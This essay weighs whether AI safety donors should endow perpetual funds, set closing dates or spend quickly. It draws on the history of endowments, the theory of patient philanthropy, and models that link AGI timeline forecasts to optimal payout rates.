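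A donor can give later people equal weight and still oppose a perpetual fund, because equal weight does not require equal spending in every generation. If AI could cause an irreversible disaster within twenty years, spending everything before then may be the most useful thing a donor can do for people in 2100.

### Whether a lasting institution keeps its knowledge

Turgot did not believe that founders could pass on their zeal. He wrote that a person entering a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity, while the staff chat over the groans of the sick. A guaranteed income makes this worse, because the staff no longer have to earn it, and any inspectors become lazy too. When a hospital's income shrank, its managers removed beds and kept the chaplains. Brown and colleagues found something similar in modern universities, which cut academics but not administrators after endowment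 losses.

On the other side, Crooked Timber's *Private University Endowments* (2008) quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who called stable institutions that create knowledge "a very great social good". Solum valued them because they follow academic standards and do not have to please markets or voters. This is a good argument for institutions that last for decades, particularly when their results take that long to appear, but a weaker one for perpetuity. Hansmann found it hard to name a prominent private university that had disappeared for lack of money, so protecting a tradition may not require a huge reserve.

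Much of an institute's knowledge leaves with its people. Hansmann guessed that academics would stay at one university for about twenty years on average, so even a perpetual institute has to keep teaching newcomers what their predecessors knew. An institute that plans its closure can publish its methods and help its teams move elsewhere together. It would still lose working relationships and some unwritten skill, but much less than if its money ran out suddenly.

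Turgot wanted to replace foundations with voluntary associations, whose subscribers could watch how the money was spent and stop paying if they disliked it. AI safety funding already works much like this. The weakness is that donors may also stop paying for reasons unrelated to the work, as happened when the FTX Future Fund collapsed.

### The reasons that survive

Hansmann found four reasons for endowments more convincing than fairness. An endowment can carry an institution through bad years, protect its reputation, preserve its intellectual freedom, and pass on values that the present generation prizes.

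Hansmann doubted that universities were acting on them, partly because their spending rules make the budget absorb the endowment's losses instead of using the endowment to protect the budget. Yale's budget stagnated in real terms during the 1970s, yet the university took an average of only 2.2% a year from its endowment, net of new gifts. Yale could have taken far more. By 1986 the endowment was 4.4 times the yearly budget, and Hansmann calculated that it could have replaced all of Yale's federal funding for twenty years.

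An AI safety institute's need for a buffer justifies keeping several years of spending in reserve, but not a perpetual fund. The wish to pass on values comes closer to justifying one, because a donor may fear that later generations will stop taking AI's dangers seriously. Hansmann replies that good research and well-trained people may shape those generations' values more than a portfolio can. That seems right unless the donor expects concern about AI to fade for a long time and then become important again.

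Many funds are perpetual even though nobody made this argument for them. Hansmann reports that few founders of large American foundations forbade their boards to spend the capital, but most boards behaved as if it were forbidden. He suspects that trustees, who often come from business, watch the size of the fund because they can measure it more easily than the quality of the work.

No donor can guarantee perpetuity. The Chinese state seized the wealth of Buddhist monasteries in 845, and the English crown did the same to Christian ones in the sixteenth century. *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017) describes the loss of school endowments, most of which had been "perpetual". HistPhil (2025), a blog on the history of philanthropy, argues that the US government's recent attacks on universities have reopened the question of what large endowments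 are for.

### How long a donor's wishes should bind others

Turgot thought the state could redirect or abolish an old foundation whenever the public good required it. John Stuart Mill took a more moderate position in *Endowments* (1869). He called it a superstition that a man who died five hundred years ago could still decide how to use a piece of land. But he opposed reformers who wanted every charitable gift to go through a public authority, because officials would approve only what the majority already liked. His example was a man who had left money for an animal hospital, an idea that the newspapers mocked but Mill thought very useful.

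Mill proposed protecting a donor's instructions for fifty or a hundred years, unless they did clear public harm. After that, the state could change the purpose, provided the new one was also permanent, which was meant to stop governments from using the money to cover a deficit. He expected that a good but unpopular idea would often become normal within that time, leaving the money free for something else. Research on the dangers of advanced AI was an eccentric cause twenty years ago but attracted over $500 million from philanthropists in 2025, so by Mill's standard it needs this protection much less than it did.

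Others wanted a shorter period. The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments*, a reply published the same month, argued that thirty to forty years was enough to test any scheme, since donors would also endow some very silly ones. In 1955 the American legal scholar Lewis Simes proposed that, after thirty years, courts stop enforcing bans on spending a trust's capital. A Capital Research Center study (1998) argued that foundations should close within 25 years of the donor's death, but that donors should decide this for themselves.

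Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, had already chosen the same limit. He gave his reasons in two 1929 magazine articles, "The Burden of Wealth" in the *Saturday Evening Post* and "Principles of Public Giving" in the *Atlantic Monthly*. JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929) reprinted long passages from the first. Rosenwald thought people could know the needs of their own time and make a reasonable guess at their children's. He thought saving for later centuries showed a lack of confidence in future generations, who he believed would be just as humane and able. He also did not want the fortunes of his day to influence the nation's affairs five hundred years later.

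His own fund, incorporated in 1917, had grown from $10 million to $35 million. He required its trustees to spend all of it, including the capital, within 25 years of his death. He died in January 1932, and according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline.

The Rosenwald Fund's closing date did not protect it from a bad investment policy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation* reports that the fund held only Sears shares, which fell from $190 in October 1929 to $10 in June 1932. The fund's president cut staff, and Rosenwald suggested merging it with two other foundations. A donor who gives an institute AI shares and a closing date would expose it to the same danger.

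### When a purpose is achieved or becomes impossible

If a restricted fund outlives its purpose, a court can sometimes replace that purpose with a similar one under a doctrine called *cy-près* (old French for "as near as possible"). The trustees or the state's attorney general must ask the court to act and show that the original purpose has become clearly impracticable. Hansmann considers this a limited remedy, because few people have the right to bring a case and those who do have little incentive to use it.

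The doctrine would fit AI safety badly. Research on controlling language models could become nearly worthless if developers moved to a different kind of system, but a fund for that research would still have a practicable purpose, because researchers could still study language models. The trustees would therefore have a weak case for changing the fund's purpose, even though the money would be much more useful elsewhere.

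The industrialist Andrew Carnegie tried to avoid this problem when he gave $10 million to found the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 1910. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* quotes his instruction that, once universal peace arrived, the trustees should use the income to banish "the next most degrading evil or evils". He also let them choose their methods. In a passage quoted by the Carnegie Medal of Philanthropy, he told them to ask "from age to age" how they could best help humanity.

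The trustees used this freedom cautiously. Many peace activists had hoped for a powerful campaigning body, but Encyclopedia.com's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* describes how the endowment became an early policy research institute instead. A broad purpose lets a fund adapt but gives the founder little control over what the trustees do.

In February 1914 Carnegie founded a second peace organisation, the Church Peace Union (now the Carnegie Council), with a different instruction for what to do once war was abolished. In his letter to the trustees, which the Council has published, he wrote that the trust would then have fulfilled its mission and that they should use its income to help the deserving poor. He thought this would happen "sooner than expected". The First World War began that summer, and neither organisation has yet had to apply its clause.

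The wording of such a clause matters a great deal. In the 1920s the Carnegie Endowment campaigned for the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a treaty in which governments renounced war. If Carnegie had defined success as a treaty outlawing war, his trustees could have moved on to the next evil when it was signed in 1928, eleven years before the Second World War.

### What "solved" and "too late" could mean in a deed

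An AI safety donor should likewise define "solved" by results rather than by the passage of a law or treaty. For example, the deed could treat the technical problem as solved when independent testers have shown, through several generations of the most capable systems, that those systems reliably do what their overseers intend. It could treat the funding problem as solved when governments and companies pay for so much good work that the fund's money adds little. A binding halt to AI development would meet neither definition, because people would still have to enforce it and might later end it.

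Carnegie planned for success, but an AI safety fund also has to plan for failure. It could be too late because people have lost control of AI systems and cannot regain it, in which case the money would probably be useless. It could also be too late because companies and governments have already made the decisions the fund was trying to influence, for better or worse. The trustees could then still use the money for another cause, and the deed should name one so that they do not need to go to court.

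The two clauses therefore need different timing. Trustees can respond to success after it happens, but they have to act before failure, so they must rely on a forecast. A deed might require faster spending once two out of three outside assessors believe that, within five years, developers will probably build AI that people cannot correct or shut down. Since forecasters make mistakes, the first such finding could release half of the capital and a second finding a year later could release the rest. The institute's own staff should not be the assessors, because they would lose their jobs if it closed.

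### Closing dates, reviews, votes and triggers

A closing date is the simplest alternative to perpetuity, and its financial effect is easy to calculate. The table shows how much a $100 million fund could spend each year if it earned a steady real return of 4%.

| When the fund closes | Yearly spending | Extra spending compared with a perpetual fund |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | $12.3M | 208% |
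| After 25 years | $6.4M | 60% |
| After 50 years | $4.7M | 16% |
| After 100 years | $4.1M | 2% |
| Never | $4.0M | None |

A closing date a century away hardly changes the budget, so the choice between Mill's upper limit and perpetuity is almost entirely about who should control the money in the distant future. A 25-year limit makes a large difference to what the fund can do now. It also doesn't require anyone to judge whether the work has succeeded, which partly answers Turgot's complaint that inspectors need inspectors, but the donor may pick the wrong date.

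Under a ten-year review, the trustees decide every decade whether to continue the fund. This works much better if the fund closes unless they vote to renew it, because otherwise they can avoid the question. If each review had a 90% chance of ending in renewal, the fund would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten reviews. The trustees should decide two or three years before each deadline, so that staff have time to find other work if the fund is going to close.

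A deed can also let trustees vote to release capital, perhaps by a two-thirds majority. This is the most flexible arrangement, but trustees may never use it. In 1985 boards were free to spend about a third of the average American university's endowment. At Yale, withdrawals minus new gifts exceeded 4.5% of the endowment in only one year between 1920 and 1985.

A trigger removes some of that discretion by requiring faster spending after a defined event. If it required the trustees of the $100 million fund to spend a third of the remaining capital each year, the first payment would be $33 million, up from $4 million a year before, and the first five would total about $91 million. Few institutes could use eight times their usual budget well at short notice, so the trustees would need to keep an up-to-date list of projects and organisations that could absorb the money.

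For most AI safety funds, a closing date about 25 years away seems a better starting point than perpetuity. It works better when combined with a trigger for earlier spending and a power for trustees to release capital before the trigger applies. The deed could allow ten-year extensions, but only if outside assessors agree that the problem remains and that other funders still neglect it.

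## The general case for saving now and giving later

A donor who sets a closing date 25 years away assumes the money will do more good before then than after. The economists Robin Hanson and Philip Trammell have argued that the reverse is usually true, and that many donors should invest their money for decades before giving it away. Trammell would consider waiting for centuries. This strategy is called *patient philanthropy*.

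### Why waiting could do more good

Hanson argued for saving now and giving later at a talk in Berkeley in April 2013. According to Wei's summary in *Efficient Charity Donation*, he argued that investment returns have exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years, so invested money grows faster than the benefits of money given today.

Hanson later argued from a weaker premise in *If More Now, Less Later*, which requires only that real returns are positive and that future people will need help as much as people do now. Someone who saves a dollar expects the proceeds to help their future self more than anything the dollar could buy today, including medicine or training. A donor can make the same trade on behalf of the people they want to help. The argument fails for people who save nothing and borrow all they can, and Hanson accepts that a donor might help them sooner. He also accepts that donors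 should give now if worthy recipients are running out or the present is unusually dangerous. Otherwise, he advises donors to wait until the end of their lives but to give while still alive, so that they can control how the money is spent.

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell explained why donors can gain by investing and giving later. Suppose investments earn 6% a year after inflation, and doing a given amount of good becomes 4% more expensive each year because people are getting richer. The other two percentage points exist because most people would rather have things sooner, so they save only if they are paid extra to wait. A donor who cares equally about every year receives that extra payment without minding the wait.

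At 6% a year, $100 would grow to about $33,900 over a century, or 339 times the original sum. But doing good would cost about 50 times as much by then, so the donor could do nearly seven times as much good as today.

Governments discount the future too. In *Give Later*, the economist Eva Vivalt gives the example of the first Trump administration, which used discount rates of up to 7% and could therefore justify doing almost nothing about climate change. Trammell's favourite example is that a buyer who leases out a plot of land for the next hundred years gets back about 90% of the purchase price, so the right to use the land after that costs only about 10%.

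### The best yearly payout

A patient funder still has to decide how much to spend each year. The usual method comes from a 1928 model of saving by the economist Frank Ramsey, which Trammell adapted for philanthropy. It has three inputs:

- *r* is the real return on the fund.
- *d* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the funder expects money to lose its use for doing good.
- *h* measures diminishing returns, as γ did earlier.

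On the best schedule, moving a dollar from one year to the next cannot do any more good. A saved dollar grows by *r* but loses *d*, so saving has an advantage of *r* − *d*. Spending has to rise fast enough to cancel that advantage by making later dollars less valuable. Each 1% rise in spending lowers the value of an extra dollar by *h*%, so spending should rise by (*r* − *d*)/*h* a year. If the funder always pays out the same share *s*, spending grows as fast as the fund does, at *r* − *s*. Therefore

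r − s = (r − d)/h, which gives s = (d + (h − 1)r)/h.

When *h* is 1, the best payout rate equals *d* whatever the return, because a higher return increases the number of later dollars and reduces the value of each in the same proportion.

A $100 million fund with a 4% return and an *h* of 1 should spend $500,000 in the first year if *d* is 0.5%, and $5 million if *d* is 5%. Yearly spending on the slower schedule would overtake spending on the faster one after about 52 years. After a century, the fund would be spending about $16 million a year on the slower schedule and less than $2 million on the faster one. A US private foundation could not follow the slower schedule, because its legal minimum payout is close to 5%, but a donor-advised fund could.

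The return matters once *h* is above 1.

| Diminishing returns (*h*) | *d* = 0.5%, return 4% | *d* = 0.5%, return 7% | *d* = 5%, return 4% | *d* = 5%, return 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 6.0% |

Work that must happen in order, such as research in which each result depends on the last, cannot use a huge sum at once. It therefore has a high *h*, and even a very patient funder should start paying for it early. If *h* is well below 1, the formula can give a negative rate, meaning the funder should save everything for now.

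The model assumes a steady return. For risky investments, *r* should be the certainty-equivalent return that Campbell and Martin used. With an average return of 6%, a volatility of 15% and an *h* of 2, the certainty-equivalent return is 3.75%. If *d* is 0.5%, the payout is then 2.1%.

The formula also treats everyone who funds the same work as a single funder. In the interview, Trammell roughly estimated that effective altruists as a group were spending 5% of their assets a year. With an *h* of 1, that would be right for a discount rate of 5%, which seemed high to him. A small donor who thinks the others are spending too fast should therefore save everything, not just a little more. In the simplest versions of the model in Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), funders divide in this way, with patient ones spending nothing early on and impatient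 ones spending nothing later. The impatient funders gain from moving first, since they can spend all their money early and rely on the patient funders to pay for the later years.

### What belongs in the discount rate

A funder who values future people equally with present people still has reasons to discount future giving, because the money may never achieve its purpose. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (Michael Dickens, 2020) gives the most detailed breakdown of these reasons.

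| Reason for discounting | Dickens's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct | 0.001–0.2% |
| Advanced AI makes money useless, for good or ill | 0.001–3% |
| A government seizes the fund | 0–0.05% |
| An institution loses its founder's values | 0.5% |
| Opportunities to do good get worse or better | 10% to −10% |

Dickens puts the total for an institution at 0.5–2.3%, excluding the last row. But the upper ends of the other rows add up to about 3.75%, mostly because of the AI row, which depends on AI timelines.

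The estimate of seizure risk comes from stock market history. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China expropriated investors wholesale between 1900 and 2018. The estimate of the risk that a fund loses its values is weaker. It also includes seizure, and it comes from what Trammell called a "cursory look" at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years. At an annual risk of 0.5%, a fund has a 37% chance of lasting 200 years with its purpose intact, compared with about 1% at an annual risk of 2.3%.

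Changes in the quality of opportunities could outweigh every other factor, and nobody knows whether opportunities will get better or worse. A *d* of 0.5% fits a funder who expects them to stay about as good as they are, while a *d* of 5% would usually require them to get worse by several per cent a year.

If *h* is 1, a 1% yearly risk of extinction that nobody can reduce raises the best payout rate by only one percentage point. Trammell pointed out that people feel a stronger urge to spend than this because they assume the money could lower the risk. If it could, that would be a separate and much better reason to give now, because it would make today's spending more valuable.

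### Objections and replies

Later trustees may not share the founder's values. Trammell gives the example of medieval religious orders that took vows of poverty but had palaces 200 years later. Reformers then founded stricter branches, but the money stayed with the old ones. A founder can reduce this risk by making it easier for outsiders to sue the trustees, or by having committee members replaced one at a time. Dickens suggests splitting the money among several funds in different countries, which makes a total loss much less likely but doesn't change the average loss.

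A change of values can also be an improvement. In *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill says he would trust his future self's values if they came from reflection and argument, but not if they came from bias. A donor who becomes rich and then concludes that the rich owe nothing to others has probably been swayed by bias.

The best opportunities may also come early. MacAskill cites the eradication of smallpox, which cost $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, at most about $27 per life. Efforts against polio and measles have been harder and more expensive. The world is also getting richer, so many people will need less help. Waiting, however, gives donors time to learn. According to Dickens's table, the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of the cost of doing as much good as saving a life through its most cost-effective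 charity fell from $3,401 in 2013 to $480 in 2019, although part of the fall may reflect changes in GiveWell's methods.

MacAskill guesses that opportunities are getting worse on balance, but he shows that waiting can still be better than giving now. In his example, the best option available today has a value of 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new option worth 2 will appear, and otherwise the best existing option loses 20% of its value. A donor who waits up to seven years for the better option, a strategy MacAskill calls "watch then pounce", has a 52% chance of finding it, so waiting has an expected value of 1.04. If the donor takes the declining option when nothing better appears, waiting up to five years is enough to beat giving now.

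The example leaves out the risk of losing the fund. If each year carried a 5% risk of loss and only a 2% chance of a new opportunity, waiting for that opportunity would be worth a little over half as much as giving now, before any investment returns. Waiting suits causes where great opportunities are fairly common and donors can recognise them.

MacAskill argues that gifts do not keep compounding faster than investments, as some donors think they do. Studies have found yearly returns of 30–39% on cash given to very poor people, far above stock market returns, but he says the donor does not control those gains and cannot keep reinvesting them at the same rate. The recipients spend some of the money, and the benefits spread until they grow only as fast as the world economy, at about 2.25% a year. Over 30 years, benefits growing at that rate would almost double, while money invested at 5% would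 grow 4.3 times. The benefits of a later gift would grow just as fast at first, if people that poor still existed.

This reply doesn't work for gifts that bring in more money for the same cause. MacAskill's example is Giving What We Can, a group he co-founded that encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income. By its own lowest estimate, each dollar it received led to $6 for effective charities. Trammell counts such gifts as investments, but only if the new donors will also be patient, and he warns that some of them would have given to similar causes anyway. Training researchers who go on to train others works similarly, and for a small field it is probably the best alternative to a financial endowment.

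Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave them $10 billion and they put it in an index fund, it would grow as fast as if the donor had invested it there. If they preferred to spend it, they would presumably have good reasons, and a donor who invests it instead overrides their choice. Patient donors can answer that they want to help different people, many of whom are not yet born and have no say in what today's recipients do. This answer works only if those people will need the money enough, which is doubtful if they will be much richer.

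A fund that succeeded for long enough would also become a target. Trammell recalled that Islamic charitable trusts, called *waqfs*, came to own roughly a tenth to a quarter of the economy in Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire before governments seized many of them. In *Let Us Give To Future*, Hanson quotes an account of a trust that a New York lawyer set up for Hartwick College in the 1930s and that was due to mature in 2936. The New York Times warned in 1961 that the trust "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". Hanson answers in *Ancestor Worship is Efficient* that huge patient funds would push interest rates down, which would lead businesses and governments to take better care of the future. But lower rates would also remove the profit from waiting.

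The deepest disagreement is about whether the present is unusually influential. MacAskill's 2019 essay *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* doubted that it is, because if civilisation could last for thousands of centuries, it would be a striking coincidence for this one to matter most. Vivalt adds that people throughout history have believed this about their own time, and now regards the belief as a bias.

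One reply is that some centuries offer more influence than others. Humanity can go extinct only once, so people who live before a period of danger have an influence that nobody can have afterwards. In support, Dickens calculates that if the risk of extinction stayed at 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 500 million. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high today and also expects a long future must believe that the risk will fall steeply, which would make the present unusual.

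The coincidence argument is also weaker than it seems, because giving now can be justified even if the present is not the best moment in history. Present opportunities only have to be better than those the fund is likely to reach later, by more than the fund's growth would make up for. In Trammell's example, money does nearly seven times as much good after a century of saving, so giving now would be justified if present opportunities were at least seven times as good as those of the next century.

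Trammell accepts that donors who expect AI to transform the world within about ten years should spend a lot now. He also saw about a one-in-three chance that within five years he would think he had recommended too much saving. Another forum post, *Patient vs urgent longtermism*, tentatively advises even donors who care most about the distant future to spend more now.

### "Investing to Give" and the Patient Philanthropy Fund

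Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, tried to put numbers on the question in *Investing to Give*. It imagined a donor with $1 million who could give it away at once or invest it in shares for ten years. The estimate multiplies three factors:

1. how much the investment grows;
2. how likely the money is to survive and still go to high-impact work;
3. how much better or worse the best opportunities will be in ten years.

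For a donor who wants to benefit the long-term future, investing to give later had an estimated 70% chance of doing more good than giving now. The estimated average was nine times as much good, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times. For helping people alive today, the chance was 50% and the average was 2.1 times. For reducing animal suffering in the near term, the chance was 60% and the average was 4.2 times.

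The ninefold average depends mainly on the third factor. Founders Pledge expected the money to roughly double in ten years, which is growth to about 1.5 times its original value after inflation of 3% a year. Most of the rest of the gain came from experts' estimates. Many of them saw a meaningful chance that ten years of learning would make the best opportunities more than ten times as good. The field they had in mind was very new, the experts did not all agree, and Founders Pledge acknowledged important limits in how it had chosen and questioned them. If opportunities stayed as good as they were, the gain would be about 50%, less any risk of losing the fund. The estimate also left out gifts that attract more money or people, which Founders Pledge thought might match or beat investing.

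Founders Pledge later created the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Vox (2021) covered in an article about a charity that would not pay out for centuries. The plan was to invest members' donations and spend them whenever they would do the most good, "whether this is in five years or in 500 years". *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a forum post that uses data from 2025, still lists the fund as an option for donors, but a few years is hardly long enough to test a strategy that could run for centuries.

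### Benjamin Franklin's bequests

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, in two funds that ran for 200 years. According to Vox, the idea began as a joke by the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, who imagined Franklin leaving money to collect interest for centuries. Franklin thanked him and changed his will to set up the funds.

Each city was to lend the money at 5% interest to married men under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and wanted to start a business (Schwartz 2009, *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving*). In his will, quoted in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*, Franklin predicted that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. According to My Modern Met,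 he projected that each city would have more than £4 million at the end of the second century.

In 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2.3 million. Carosa (2017) calculates that Boston missed Franklin's target by nearly 33% and Philadelphia by almost 70%. Those percentages seem to convert the target at the exchange rate of around 1990, when a pound was worth less than $2, rather than the rate in Franklin's day, about $4.55. At the earlier rate the target was about $18.5 million per city, and Boston reached 27% of it and Philadelphia 12%.

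A small difference in returns explains most of the gap. If both cities took out three-quarters of the money after the first century, as planned, the two funds together grew by about 4.1% a year before inflation. That is less than one percentage point below Franklin's 5%, but over two centuries the difference cost them four-fifths of the money they would have had.

The loans were part of the problem, because Franklin's rules for borrowers became hard to follow as the economy changed, and his projection assumed that the whole fund would earn 5% without interruption. Carosa, in *The Tale of Two Trusts*, also blames the reliance on public officials to manage the money. Management clearly mattered, since the cities began with the same sum and instructions but had different results. Boston's fund was about three times as large as Philadelphia's by 1890 and five times as large by the early 1950s,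 but only about twice as large at the end.

Spending the money was difficult too. Mental Floss's *200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia* describes how Bostonians argued from 1890 to 1904 over how to use the first payout, while critics accused some aldermen of spending it on pleasure trips. The city finally built a trade school, with help from Andrew Carnegie. Philadelphia put its share towards a science museum, the Franklin Institute. Both projects were reasonably close to what Franklin wanted, so the funds kept their purpose better than critics of perpetual foundations might have expected.

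Schwartz estimates that the £1,000 in each of Franklin's funds was worth roughly $100,000 in 2008 dollars. The final $7.3 million was worth about $12 million in 2008 dollars, which implies a real return of about 2.8% a year once the first payout is included. If incomes grew by 2% a year and the cost of doing good rose with them, waiting 200 years let Franklin do nearly five times as much good as he could have done in 1790. But he could not have known that both funds would survive. Given Trammell's 37% chance of a fund lasting that long, he could have expected to do less than twice as much good by waiting.

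## How expected AI progress changes the spending rate

Franklin's funds could grow for two centuries because money stayed useful throughout. Many funders of AI safety think their money may stay useful for only a few years. They expect *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. They think it could make grants pointless, either because people lose control of AI or because AI makes the world so rich and capable that a charity's money would add almost nothing.

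### From a forecast to a payout rate

If AGI would make money useless, the yearly chance of its arrival belongs in the patient funder's discount rate, *d*. Statisticians call this chance, given that the event has not happened yet, the *hazard rate*. If it stays constant, it follows from the median of a forecast:

hazard rate = ln 2 ÷ median wait in years.

If the median arrival date is four years away, this rate is 0.693 ÷ 4 ≈ 17.3%. The chance of arrival within a given year is slightly lower, about 16%, because the formula treats the risk as continuous. Adding half a percentage point for other risks gives a *d* of 17.8%, and with an *h* of 1, the best payout rate is also 17.8%.

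The table assumes a real return of 5% and the same half point for other risks.

| Median wait for AGI | Hazard rate | Best payout if *h* is 1 | Best payout if *h* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69% | 70% | 37% |
| 2 years | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 years | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| 5 years | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| 10 years | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 25 years | 3% | 3% | 4% |

These rates are also continuous, so a fund on the top row with an *h* of 1 would spend about half of its opening value in the first year, not 70%. Even so, a forecast of a few years raises the payout far above the 4% or 5% that suits a perpetual fund.

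The table also assumes that AGI always makes money useless. If it did so in only half of cases and changed nothing in the rest, a four-year median would add 8.7 points to *d* instead of 17.3, and the best payout with an *h* of 1 would be about 9%.

### What forecasters expect now

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

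Their main evidence comes from METR, a group that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the speed-up.

Ajeya Cotra, who has led grantmaking for technical AI safety, expects slower progress, with AI outperforming the top human experts in the early 2030s, according to StationLM's *It's Crunch Time*, a summary of an interview with her. If that means a median at the start of 2032, the hazard rate from January 2027 is about 14%, compared with 69% for a median one year away.

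Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

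A trustee who is unsure which forecast to believe should average the expected waits, not the hazard rates. With an *h* of 1, the best payout rate is one divided by the average number of years the money will stay useful. At a constant hazard rate, a one-year median means an average wait of 1.4 years, and a five-year median means 7.2 years. A trustee who gives the two forecasts equal weight therefore expects about 4.3 useful years and should spend about 23% a year. Averaging the hazard rates would give 42%, which would leave too little money if AGI comes later.

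The spending rate should also fall if AGI does not arrive. After two years without it, the faster forecast would look much less likely, and the same trustee should spend about 17%. Spending a larger share of a fund in its early years is called *front-loading*. Here, uncertainty about when AGI will arrive justifies it even if early grants are no better than later ones.

Forecasts can change faster than budgets. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which implies a hazard rate of about 29%. By November the whole group had moved to 2027,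 which more than doubled the implied rate in three months.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

A model based on a hazard rate treats AI safety work as a single thing that money buys. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, October 2022) was the first detailed attempt to model what the money does before AGI arrives. It models one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well.

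The funder can spend on *research* or *influence*. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe models, while influence is control over how companies and governments develop AI. Each is a stock that grows with spending and depreciates over time. Unspent money grows partly through investment and partly because the community attracts new donors.

Spending has strongly diminishing returns. In the central case, doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the budget for influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Influence has a half-life of less than three years, because the companies the funder has influenced may fall behind others. It also becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it, up to 50 times its 2015 price.

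The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness, in which one can partly replace the other. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where *S* is preparedness, *S*₀ is the level that gives even odds, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Extra work has little effect when the field is hopelessly unprepared or almost fully prepared, and the most effect in between. Cook and Corlouer multiply the chance of success in each year by the chance that AGI arrives in that year, discount the result by 2% a year for other catastrophes, and add up the years. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest total.

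The model can include a warning period, which Cook and Corlouer call a "fire alarm". In this period, the funder knows that AGI is close and can spend part of the remaining money on last-minute work. Their main results do not include the warning period.

The next table shows the best average annual spending for 2022–2030, as a share of the fund. The percentages in the first column are the chances of success if AGI had arrived immediately.

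| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year on these risks. Difficulty has opposite effects at the two ends of the table, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with a hard problem and decades to work on it can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part of the curve. If only a few years are left, the money doesn't have time to grow enough, so the funder has to spend heavily and hope to reach the steep part anyway.

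The best schedule did 5–15% better in most cases than spending only the returns. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain raises a 30% chance of success to 33%. They look small partly because money in this model grows by 20% a year at first, so a funder who spends only the returns is already spending 20% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule did 39% better with a problem of medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but less than 2% better with a hard problem and a 2050 median.

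The best spending rate rose in tests that assumed a higher discount rate, weaker diminishing returns, or research and influence that cannot replace each other. A fund ten times as large should also spend at a much higher rate, because it can reach the steep part of the curve quickly. When the money grew more slowly, the best rate fell but still exceeded the fund's growth rate. Research that has to happen in sequence and research that many teams can do in parallel both called for faster spending than the neutral case, and Cook and Corlouer could not yet explain the result for sequential research.

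A six-month warning period in which the funder could spend a tenth of the money raised the discounted chance of success by 36%. A one-year period in which the funder could spend a fifth raised it by 56%. Including a warning period also made the best schedule spend more beforehand. A fund should therefore keep some money that it can spend within weeks, and a plan for using it, but should not hold back the rest because a warning might come.

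The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had sometimes spent only five minutes on one. In November 2022 he tried to find a spending schedule that would work well despite uncertainty about nearly all of them. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% until then and 6% afterwards. He used few random samples and warned that more would make the results more reliable. Still, the gap between these rates and 35% shows how much the higher figures depend on confidence in short timelines.

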